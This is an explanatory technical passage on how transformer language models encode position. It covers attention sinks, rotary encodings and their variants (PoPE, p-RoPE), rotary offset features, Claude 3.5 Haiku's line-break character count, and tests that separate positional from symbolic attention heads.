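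A fixed landmark at position 0 lets a relative encoding express absolute position, because the distance from position $m$ to the landmark is $m$. Suppose a head gives BOS a score of $4\cos(0.01\,m)$, using one slow rotary frequency, and gives every other token a score of 0. The weight on BOS is then

$$\frac{e^{4\cos(0.01\,m)}}{e^{4\cos(0.01\,m)} + m},$$

which is 0.92 at position 5 and 0.08 at position 100. Without the rotation, the score would stay at 4 and the weight at position 100 would be 0.35. The mask and RoPE both contribute to the signal here. Later layers can read it from how much of the BOS token's value the head has added to the stream, much as they could read the $1/i$ signal in a NoPE model. A head that gives BOS nearly all its attention at every position, by contrast, outputs nearly the same vector everywhere and conveys nothing about position.

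Many heads attend to the first token in this indiscriminate way. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most later tokens, whatever its content. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the sink belongs to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token or to the first position by moving BOS to position 8. In both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral, at least one head then gave position 8 more than 90% of its attention on average. In Llama, replacing BOS with an uncommon word reduced attention to position 0 to below 5%. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the sink follows the BOS token.

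But position also matters. After the move, position 0 in Llama still received 59% of the attention of the head that attended to it most. Qwen has no BOS token, and its sink forms on whatever token comes first. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* fed the older LLaMA 7B each vocabulary entry alone as the first token, and the great majority of entries, not just BOS, developed the unusually long vector.

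A rotary model can recognise the first position because the attention output there is the token's own value, not mixed with the values of other tokens. In a text that repeats a single token, this is true at every position. So if that token develops the long vector in LLaMA 7B when it comes first, it should do so at every position in the repeated text.

Heads that attend to the sink pass on different information in different models. Ruscio and colleagues compared each head's output at position 64 across texts. In Llama 3.2 1B, outputs from the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 between texts, compared with 0.14 for the 10% that attend to it least. In Qwen, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance in the main component of two heads' outputs. Both heads gave nearly all their attention to that token, so they mostly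 pass on its identity rather than its distance.

#### Replacing the BOS embedding

To test whether the position-0 vector causes absolute-position effects, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding in Llama 3.2 3B with that of a random vocabulary entry. For queries at positions 0 to 4, $\Delta R^2$ fell about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. But the explanation relies on position 0 having a constant vector, and they ran this test with the causal mask off, so position 0 attended to the whole text and its vector was no longer constant.

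Replacing the vector at position 0 with an average from the middle of the same text lowered $\Delta R^2$ by 22% when done in layer 11 alone, but raised it by 28% when done in every layer. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the replacement introduced variation between texts that was counted as position in the regression. If side effects can be that large, they may also account for part of the 40% drop. The drop might also reflect the loss of a recognisable BOS token among the few keys available to early queries. Repeating the replacement with the mask on, and replacing a token at another position as a control, would make the test more informative.

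In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position lowered $\Delta R^2$ by only 3%. Zeroing the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8%, while zeroing 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. The larger drop from zeroing random heads is evidence against the idea that the heads attending most to the sink are the main carriers of absolute position.

Ruscio and colleagues take the 3% as evidence that the position signal is spread over many directions. The figure is less striking given that they attribute only 18% of $\Delta R^2$ in this model to the residual stream. Erasing one direction is also a poor test if position lies on a curve, as it does in GPT-2, or if later layers recompute it.

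### Rotary encoders without a mask

Encoders, which like BERT have no causal mask, show how much position RoPE can supply without the mask's help. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, chose encoders for this reason. They trained six-layer models from scratch on about 22 billion tokens, with the task of filling in hidden words, and varied the position encoding. They then fitted linear probes to the output of each layer on 512-token texts. One probe predicted a token's position in the text, and another predicted how far through its sentence the token was, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These are the values of $R^2$ on texts that they had not used for fitting:

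| Encoding | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position in the text** | | | | | | |
| Learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| **Progress through the sentence** | | | | | | |
| Learned vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
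| Learned relative bias | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| RoPE | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Always guessing the middle of a 512-token text gives a typical error of 148 tokens. An $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 15 tokens. The rotary encoder's best $R^2$, 0.32, corresponds to about 122 tokens, which is little better than guessing the middle. A linear probe could miss a curved representation, so these values are a lower limit on the position information present.

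By contrast, in Haviv and colleagues' causal NoPE model, a nonlinear probe recovered position from the middle layers about as well as in a model with learned position vectors. These results come from different probes and models, but together they suggest that rotary language models get most of their absolute position information from the causal mask.

The small amount of absolute position information in the rotary encoder may come from the edges of the text. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds that rotary image models, which also have no causal mask, anchor absolute position at the edge of the image. Their rotations depend on the row and column of each image patch. With all rotations switched off, position probes fell to chance in all four rotary models. When only the early layers had their rotations switched off, later layers could rebuild position.

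For learned vectors, the paper by Lequeu and colleagues gives two values for the last layer, 0.24 in its table and 0.34 in its main text. The value of 0.24 seems more likely, because a third probe, which predicted a sentence's number within the text, scored 0.23 in the same layer. Either way, most of the linearly readable position information disappears in the last layer, as it does in GPT-2.

Lequeu and colleagues attribute the loss of position information to word prediction, which uses the whole final vector but doesn't require position. They tested this with a model that keeps position in a separate part of the residual stream. When the model also used that part to predict words, position became much harder to recover from the last layer, but recovery from earlier layers hardly changed.

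The rotary encoder tracks progress through the sentence nearly as well as the encoder with learned vectors. Punctuation shows where sentences start and end, so a model can work out this kind of position from the text itself. In the model with a separate position stream, the content part alone predicted progress through the sentence with an $R^2$ of up to 0.76, compared with at most 0.06 for the position part.

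### Position since the last line break

To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, a language model needs the number of characters since the last line break, the line width and the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicts the breaks with high probability. Anthropic has not published the model's position encoding, so the study is evidence about landmarks in general, not RoPE in particular.

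Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. In the three leading dimensions, the curve resembles a helix, like GPT-2's position vectors. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the curve isn't straight, so we can infer little about a representation's shape from a linear probe's success.

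Ten features from a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's also describe the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, for example 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, those further apart have negative similarity, and those further still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues show that these ripples in similarity arise when many distinguishable values must fit into few dimensions. They arranged 150 vectors so that each was similar only to its neighbours, then computed the best five-dimensional approximation, and the ripples appeared. The same constraint might contribute to the oscillating similarities in GPT-2, though it doesn't explain why retrained copies lack them.

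#### How the model builds the count

The token embeddings contain each token's length in characters. Several heads in the first layer combine these lengths with the distance to the last line break, using the break as an attention sink. A head attends only to the break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens.

Each head roughly estimates the character count, assuming an average of about 4 characters per token. For example, one head might attend to the line break for 8 tokens and can then spread its attention over 8 more. While it attends to the break, it supports a count of around $8 \times 4 = 32$ characters. Once the break receives no attention, the current token must be at least 16 tokens into the line, and the head supports a count of around 64. It also adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

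A single first-layer head moves the residual stream along little more than one direction, so producing the curve takes several heads that switch at different distances. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

#### How later heads read it

The model stores each line's width at the line break that ends it, on a similar curve. Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, form their queries from the current count and their keys from the stored width. Their query and key matrices turn one curve relative to the other, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. If the line width is 50, for instance, a head might attend most strongly to the previous break when the count is 45. The same head works for other widths because the turn depends on the difference between the count and the width, not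 the width itself.

A single boundary head can't reliably indicate how many characters remain on a line, because its output can be similar at different distances from the end. For example, head 0 in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering barely distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17. The summed outputs of several heads with different offsets resolve this ambiguity and represent the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through that space separates the words that fit from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

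Interventions confirm that the model uses the character count. Removing the curve's leading dimensions from an early layer substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word would have exceeded the limit. Within just the six dimensions, replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

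*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how such a curve develops in a small transformer that learns to break lines at one fixed width. Removing the character-count subspace had no effect early in training. Removing it began to have an effect as the curve formed, at about the time the model started to predict line breaks accurately.

#### How it differs from a token index

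The token index increases by 1 with each token and never restarts, whereas line position counts characters, so it rises more for longer tokens and restarts after every line break. Averaging the residual stream by token index would therefore mostly cancel the line-position signal. Gurnee and colleagues could see the curve because they aligned the tokens by their distance from the last break.

The model also has to recognise the landmark from its content, and it can pick the wrong one. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted this string into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one then also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character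 strings they tried lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that had a strong effect were mostly code symbols and delimiters, such as "||" and "}}".

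## How position and content combine in one attention score

A head that attends to a particular word at a particular distance must combine content and position in one score for each pair of tokens. When position vectors are added to token embeddings, the score is a sum of four terms, one of which depends only on content and another only on position. With RoPE, content and position enter the same cosine, so changing a word can change the distance at which the score is highest.

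### Four terms with added vectors

In the first layer of a model like GPT-2, the query comes from $x_m + p_m$ and the key from $x_n + p_n$, where $x$ is a token embedding and $p$ a position vector. Leaving out layer normalisation and the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, and writing $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

$$(x_m+p_m)^\top M\,(x_n+p_n) = x_m^\top M x_n + x_m^\top M p_n + p_m^\top M x_n + p_m^\top M p_n .$$

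| Term | Depends on | Example of what a head can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| content–content | both words | attend to an earlier copy of the current word |
| content–position | the current word, the key's position | make one word attend to the start of the text |
| position–content | the current position, the key's word | make late tokens favour full stops |
| position–position | both positions | attend to the previous token in any text |

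A head can emphasise content or position by scaling one relative to the other. Lou and Xu (2026), in *CRoPE*, illustrate this with $M$ as the identity. If the embeddings are much longer than the position vectors, the score is close to $x_m^\top x_n$ and the head matches words. If the position vectors are much longer, the score is close to $p_m^\top p_n$ and the head favours nearby positions.

Ke, He and Liu argued in 2021 that the two mixed terms are mostly noise, because a word has little to do with the absolute position where it occurs. Their encoding, TUPE, omits these terms and gives content and position separate query and key matrices.

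GPT-2 small partly fits this view. Its early previous-token heads seem to rely only on the position–position term, which makes the score rise toward later tokens, and the content–content term, which suppresses the current token. Although position vectors and token embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the mixed terms need not vanish, since $M$ can map one set of directions onto the other. For example, if all embeddings share a component $\bar x$, the mixed term $\bar x^\top M p_n$ adds the same amount to position $n$'s score for every query. A head could use this to attend to the first position from anywhere in the text.

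### When a word should set the distance

Lou and Xu describe a task that requires a head to use content and position together. One word should make the head attend one place away, and another should make it attend two places away. In their version, the head attends to later tokens, without a causal mask, but the problem is the same for earlier tokens. Suppose word A should attend to the previous token and word B to the token before that.

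The position–position term is the same for A and B, so it can't distinguish them. The content–position term can, but it depends on the key's absolute position, not its distance. Lou and Xu conclude that a single layer with added vectors can't do the task at every position.

Over a limited length it can, though at a cost that grows with the length. Let $h(w,n)$ be the content–position term for word $w$ and position $n$. Suppose A must score position $m-1$ above $m-2$ by at least $\mu$, and B must do the reverse by the same margin. If the same word occupies both earlier positions, adding the two conditions cancels every other term and leaves

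$$\big[h(A,m-1)-h(B,m-1)\big]-\big[h(A,m-2)-h(B,m-2)\big] \ge 2\mu .$$

The difference between $h(A,n)$ and $h(B,n)$ must therefore grow by $2\mu$ with every position. To give the right token 100 times the weight of the wrong one, $\mu$ has to be about 4.6, so the difference grows by about 9,200 over 1,000 positions. (A position–position term of $-\mu(r-1.5)^2$ at distance $r$, with slopes of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ per position for the two words, does the job.)

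RoPE makes the task easy. All keys can be the same, with A's query rotated back by one position and B's by two. This extends the construction for fixed-distance heads by making the distance depend on the word. Lou and Xu set these weights by hand and don't look for such heads in trained language models.

### The polar form of a rotary score

RoPE allows this because every pair of coordinates has an angle of its own before any rotation. Let pair $i$ of the query have length $\lVert q_i\rVert$ and angle $\phi^q_i$, and let pair $i$ of the key have length $\lVert k_i\rVert$ and angle $\phi^k_i$. RoPE adds $m\theta_i$ to the first angle and $n\theta_i$ to the second. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

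$$a_{m,n} = \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert\,\cos\big((n-m)\,\theta_i + \phi^k_i - \phi^q_i\big).$$

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues focus on the phase $\phi^k_i - \phi^q_i$. Both angles come from the residual stream, so both can change with the words. At distance $r = m-n$, a pair contributes most when

$$r = \frac{\phi^k_i - \phi^q_i}{\theta_i},$$

give or take whole turns.

Take one pair with a frequency of 0.1 radians per token, a query at angle 0, and vectors of length 1. If the key for "cat" has an angle of 0.3 and the key for "dog" an angle of 0.8, the scores are:

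| Distance | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Changing the word moves the highest-scoring distance from 3 to 8. The pair also gives "dog" at distance 3 and "cat" at distance 8 the same score, so this score alone can't be used to distinguish a different word from a different distance. Other frequencies can resolve the ambiguity, but the model has to learn how to combine them.

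The shift is larger at lower frequencies. A phase difference of 0.5 radians moves the peak by half a token at 1 radian per token, 5 tokens at 0.1, and 5,000 tokens at 0.0001. In the slowest pairs, a phase difference therefore acts almost entirely as a difference in content.

A rotary head can keep the phase constant if the word changes only the length of each key pair, so that the pair is $c(w)\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $c(w)$ is a number that depends on the word. But a linear map from the residual stream can easily make $c(w)$ negative for some words, which rotates the pair by half a circle. At a frequency of 0.1 radians per token, that moves the peak by about 31 tokens.

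### PoPE: removing the phase set by content

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose an encoding that rules this out, called polar coordinate position embedding, or PoPE. It turns each single coordinate of the query and key into a positive length, and lets only position set the angle:

$$a_{m,n} = \sum_{c=1}^{d_h} \sigma(q_c)\,\sigma(k_c)\,\cos\big((n-m)\,\theta_c + \delta_c\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \ln(1+e^z).$$

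The shifts $\delta_c$ are learned but don't depend on the words. Because every coordinate has its own rotation, a PoPE head has twice as many frequencies as a RoPE head of the same size.

#### Finding a letter by reference to another

The diagnostic task, Indirect Indexing, gives a model a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from the string, and a shift of up to 15 places in either direction. The model has to output the letter at that shift. In a shortened example, the string "kTbQmz" with the letter "m" and a shift of −3 has the answer "T". Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained eight-layer models on a million examples and averaged their accuracy over three runs:

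| Encoding | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8 |
| RoPE on half of the coordinates | 28.5 |
| ALiBi on half of the heads | 27.4 |
| RoPE | 11.2 |
| Learned vectors | 10.1 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 1.9 |

Guessing among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters would give 1.9%. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept the training set fairly small to test how efficiently a model learns. The result shows that rotary models learn this task slowly, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could learn it eventually.

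It also doesn't show that separating content from position is enough. ALiBi adds a distance penalty to a plain content match, so it has no phase for content to change. It still does far worse than PoPE, probably because it can't easily pick out a token at a chosen distance, which the task also requires.

PoPE's success is somewhat surprising, because the text in this task specifies a distance and PoPE removes the most direct way for a word to do that. If all shifts $\delta_c$ are zero, every cosine peaks at distance zero, and no choice of words can move the peak. If some shifts are nonzero, words can still move it by giving more weight to some coordinates than to others. The model can also divide the computation between layers. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't examine which of these the trained model does.

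#### Language models

On ordinary text the differences are much smaller. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained pairs of models on OpenWebText that differed only in their position encoding, then tested them on six benchmarks:

| Parameters | Perplexity, RoPE | Perplexity, PoPE | Mean accuracy, RoPE | Mean accuracy, PoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 21.55 | 21.33 | 45.33% | 46.19% |
| 253M | 18.88 | 18.55 | 48.76% | 48.78% |
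| 774M | 15.85 | 15.45 | 51.80% | 52.46% |

PoPE lowers perplexity by 1.0%, 1.7% and 2.5%, so the gain doesn't shrink with model size over this range. The benchmark results are less clear. At 124 million parameters, PoPE's higher average comes entirely from one benchmark, which asks for missing words in children's stories. At 774 million, PoPE scores higher on all six benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. PoPE also has a lower loss on piano music, Bach chorales and human DNA.

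The variants of PoPE that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested complicate the explanation:

| Variant | Perplexity, 124M | Perplexity, 253M |
|---|---|---|
| PoPE | 21.33 | 18.55 |
| without the shifts $\delta_c$ | 21.42 | 18.57 |
| with ReLU in place of $\sigma$ | 21.55 | 18.90 |
| without $\sigma$ | 21.57 | 18.93 |
| RoPE, for comparison | 21.55 | 18.88 |

Without $\sigma$, the coordinates can be negative, so content can again flip the phase, and the gain disappears, as the theory predicts. The extra frequencies therefore can't be the sole cause of the gain. The ReLU variant fits the theory less well, because it does no better than RoPE even though it replaces negative numbers with zero and so also prevents content from changing the phase. Perhaps training suffers because a coordinate at zero receives no gradient. Still, preventing content from changing the phase isn't enough to improve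 language modelling.

The shifts matter little. In the language models they stay near zero at low frequencies, and leaving them out raises perplexity by at most 0.09. A previous-token head would then have to lower the current token's score another way, perhaps by content, as GPT-2's early heads do.

PoPE's clearest advantage on text is at lengths beyond those in training. After training on 1,024 tokens, the PoPE models kept a stable perplexity on books up to 10,240 tokens long, while the RoPE models became much worse, especially the larger ones. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the phases of RoPE's slowest pairs, whose effects appear only at distances beyond those in training. They estimate that PoPE needs about 6% more arithmetic per layer at 1,024 tokens and 17% more at 4,096 for the 774-million-parameter model.

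### Matching content with slow rotations

Rotary models still match content well, and they can use the slow frequencies to do it. If a query and key are aligned before rotation in a pair of dimensions that turns by 1/10,000 radian per token, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so distance hardly affects the match. The cosine falls to 0.54 at 10,000 tokens and reaches −1 at about 31,400, where the pair lowers the attention score by as much as it would raise it at distance zero.

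In Gemma 7B's queries and keys, the coordinate pairs with the largest norms are the ones that rotary encoding rotates most slowly. Barbero and colleagues found that the pattern in the queries hardly changes between Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary frequency can't keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token wherever that token appears, if the text is long enough, because some distances rotate a matching key away from the query and others rotate an unrelated key toward it. The proof covers only one frequency and doesn't show how soon a real head would fail, but it suggests why Llama 3 uses a larger base. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions would make about two full turns in a 128,000-token text. At 1/500,000 radian per token, roughly Llama 3's slowest rate, the cosine of the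 rotation angle is still about 0.97 after 128,000 tokens.

#### A head that combines the two

One attention head in Gemma uses slow pairs for content and fast pairs for position. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", "m" attends to the apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues think the fast pairs detect the apostrophe one place back. They also measured how a slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, handles BOS.

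In that pair, ordinary tokens all have a query near $(-4.1, 11.3)$ and a key near $(11.2, -3.5)$, while the key of BOS is near $(-2.5, 1.3)$. Before rotation, the dot products are

$$(-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5, \qquad (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9 .$$

After division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, this one pair puts the score for BOS 6.9 above that of an ordinary token, which would by itself give BOS about 1,000 times the weight. An apostrophe in the right place still outscores BOS, with a total of around 7 compared with 2.

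According to the polar form, the contribution for BOS with those vectors rises from 24.9 to 33.9 at a distance of about 3,600 tokens and is still 21 at 8,000, close to the end of Gemma's context. For ordinary tokens, it stays below −85 over the same range. The contribution for BOS would turn negative only after about 11,300 tokens. The starting angles therefore suit the length of text that the model can read, which suggests that the slow rotation played a part in training.

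### Rotary offset features

In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) found the same arrangement in other models. Certain pairs of query and key coordinates have unusually large magnitudes in many heads and layers, and they recur at the same few frequencies. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model for code, they form visible bands around pair 12, which rotates by 0.001 radians per token.

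Jonasson describes most of these pairs as rotary offset features. He averages a head's queries and keys over all tokens and asks how a pair's contribution changes with distance. In an offset feature, the contribution is lower at every later distance, up to the context length $L$, than at distance zero. Two conditions follow. The pair must not complete a turn within the context, so

$$\theta < \frac{2\pi}{L}.$$

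The second condition concerns the starting phase $\phi = \phi^k - \phi^q$, measured from 0 to $2\pi$. The contribution is proportional to $\cos(\phi - r\theta)$. As the distance $r$ grows, the angle falls from $\phi$ through $\pi$, where the cosine is lowest, to $2\pi - \phi$, where the cosine is back at its starting value. The rotation over the whole context must stop before then, so $L\theta < 2\phi - 2\pi$, or

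$$\phi > \pi + \frac{L\theta}{2}.$$

Jonasson tested both conditions on all pairs whose average key had a length of at least 9:

| Model | Rotated coordinates per head | Pairs slow enough | Long pairs | Long pairs that are slow enough | Long pairs that meet the angle condition | With 0.1 radians of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 32 of 64 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 128 of 128 | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
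| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 of 192 | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

The DeepSeek count includes each key 16 times, because 16 query heads share it, so it represents only 29 different keys. The angle condition is stronger evidence. Slow pairs would also be long if models used them only to match content, but content matching wouldn't explain why their average angles fall in a particular range.

Gemma's apostrophe head meets both conditions, although Jonasson didn't study that model. The starting phase of its slow pair is 4.06 radians, just above the lower limit of 3.98 for a context of 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B fits the conditions less well. According to Barbero and colleagues, its long pairs begin at pair 40 of 64, which turns by about 0.0003 radians per token, above the limit of 0.00005 for a 128,000-token context. The pairs may have formed while the model trained on shorter texts.

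#### What the offset does

Adding the same constant to every token's score would have no effect, since it doesn't change the softmax output. Jonasson shows two ways these pairs can matter, using one head in Phi-1 that attends mostly to the last few tokens.

The first involves distance. The head's faster pairs produce a peak near the current token, but they come back into phase at some larger distances and produce false peaks there. Pair 12, the slow pair, lowers those false peaks by contributing about −35 at distance zero and more negative values further back. Without it, the average curve keeps its shape for the first 50 tokens, but tokens at some larger distances score nearly as high as close ones.

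The second involves content. Two tokens, the end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first line break at position 204, have keys that point in a different direction from the rest. They are the only two of more than 800 tokens for which pair 12 contributes a positive amount, and both become attention sinks. A phase set by content separates these sinks from the other tokens, much as BOS stands apart in Gemma's apostrophe head.

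Jonasson derives the distance effect from average queries and keys rather than by intervening in the running model. The analysis also leaves out Phi-1's unrotated coordinates, which could add to or offset either effect.

### Leaving the slow pairs unrotated

If slow pairs carry content, their rotation should be dispensable. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models from scratch with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs and leaves the others as in NoPE. They used texts of 8,192 tokens from either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

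| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 75% rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| p-RoPE, fastest 25% rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| RoPE on part of the coordinates, all speeds | 4.454 | 6.456 |

Rotating the fastest 75% lowers perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the second difference is best read as no change. The slowest quarter of the rotations therefore seems unnecessary at this length. Its main expected benefit is in much longer texts, which the experiment didn't cover.

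In a context of 8,192 tokens, an offset feature needs a frequency below 0.00077 radians per token. The model with 75% of its pairs rotated can't have any offset features, because it leaves every pair slower than 0.001 radians per token unrotated. Its perplexity is no worse, which suggests that slow rotation isn't essential to what these features do. An unrotated pair can separate BOS from other tokens just as well, and at any distance.

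Leaving the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated also did little harm. The fastest remaining pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, yet perplexity matched RoPE's on Wikipedia and was 0.4% higher on FlanV2. Fast rotations give a head a direct way to attend to the previous token, but a model can evidently work without the fastest ones.

### A head with mostly unrotated coordinates

The two contributions can be measured separately in models that rotate only part of each head, because the score is a sum over coordinates and splits exactly into a rotated and an unrotated part. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures them for head L14H1 in Pythia-1B, which has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. This head helps the model choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of four types,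 where the matching opening bracket can be at varying distances.

They recorded how often the matching bracket had the highest score, giving equal weight to distances from 2 to 24 tokens:

| Coordinates used | Matching bracket scores highest |
|---|---|
| all | 17.57% |
| unrotated only | 15.27% |
| rotated only | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates alone reach 87% of the full head's rate. A random choice from the 80 or fewer visible tokens would succeed in more than 1% of cases, and the rotated coordinates alone do far worse than that. They must therefore consistently give other tokens higher scores, perhaps the first or the current one. The full head does slightly better than the unrotated coordinates alone, so the rotated ones still help in some cases.

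Unrotated coordinates can carry position as well as content, because the residual stream can contain position information from the causal mask. Ji and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they replaced the key at the matching bracket with a key from the same position in another string that had a different type of opening bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, although the position and its rotation were unchanged. The replacement key also reflects different preceding brackets, so the drop may not come from the bracket type alone.

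Even with all its coordinates, the head gives its highest score to some other token in more than four out of five cases. But when Ji and colleagues removed the part of its output that points toward the closing brackets, the model's accuracy on those brackets fell by 8.2 percentage points.

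## Attention heads that select by position and heads that select by content

The Pythia head that matches brackets selects mostly by content, while Gemma's previous-token head selects mostly by position. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers swap tokens in a text and check whether attention stays at the same position or follows the token. In five rotary models, these swaps confirm that slow frequencies are associated with selection by content and faster ones with selection by position. Related experiments test whether a whole model finds an item by its place in a list or by its content, and show that the position encoding affects how much the model relies on each.

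### Swapping tokens

Suppose the last token of a text gives the earlier tokens "cat", "dog" and "owl" weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping "cat" and "owl" separates the two kinds of head:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: cat, dog, owl | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After, positional head: owl, dog, cat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After, symbolic head: owl, dog, cat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

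Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define positional and symbolic behavior using attention scores. Let $L(x,j)$ be the score that the last token gives to vector $x$ at place $j$. When the text's earlier vectors are reordered, a head behaves positionally on that text if $L$ depends only on $j$, and symbolically if $L$ depends only on $x$. The definition allows the scores to vary with the last token, so a head that looks three places back from the token "3" and five back from "5" still counts as positional.

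A head can behave both ways only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score, because

$$L(x_i,i) = L(x_j,i) = L(x_j,j).$$

The first step holds for a positional head and the second for a symbolic one. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For a random reordering $\pi$ and a random place $j$, the variance of the scores is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L(x_{\pi(j)},j)-L(x_j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(L(x_j,\pi(j))-L(x_j,j))^2\big].$$

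A head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic therefore has nearly equal scores.

The test for trained models swaps two blocks of text and takes the cosine similarity between the blocks' average attention weights before and after the swap. The positional score compares the weights at the same positions, and the symbolic score compares the weights on the same content. In the example, the positional head has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.28. If the two swapped weights were 0.4 and 0.3, its symbolic score would be 0.96, so high scores on both measures can mean that attention is spread out.

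### Frequencies in five models

Urrutia and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B on prompts that list 256 people and their favourite colours, one sentence each, and then ask for one person's colour. They swapped sentences at nine evenly spaced places in the list. In Gemma, heads in early layers are mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. But a head's label depends on the prompt, with symbolic behaviour dominating when the question is about the first sentence and positional behaviour gradually taking over as the target moves toward the end.

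The paper then scores each pair of rotary coordinates as if it were a separate head. Slowly rotating pairs behave symbolically and moderately fast ones behave positionally, which extends Barbero's findings on a few Gemma heads to whole models. The paper shows this relationship in plots but gives no correlation coefficient.

In some heads, the fastest pairs score high on both measures, which indicates even attention. This seems to conflict with the evidence that previous-token heads rely on the fastest pairs, but averaging over each sentence may explain it. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, and each sentence has about six, so the pair's ups and downs nearly cancel within a sentence. The test measures which sentence a head attends to most, so it would miss a difference in attention between neighbouring tokens.

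### Restricting a head to one frequency

To test whether frequency causes the difference, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one rotary frequency. In the index task, the text is a list of 32 tokens followed by a number, and the model has to output the token at that position in the list. In the retrieval task, each symbol comes with a number, and the model has to output the number that belongs to a given symbol. Each model was trained on 40,960 examples. The frequencies ranged from zero to 0.19 radians per token, which makes one full turn over the text.

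Low frequencies worked for retrieval but not for the index task, and higher frequencies worked for the index task but not for retrieval. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them. The geometry explains both failures. An index head can use the same construction as a fixed-distance head, and slow rotations again give neighbouring positions almost equal scores.

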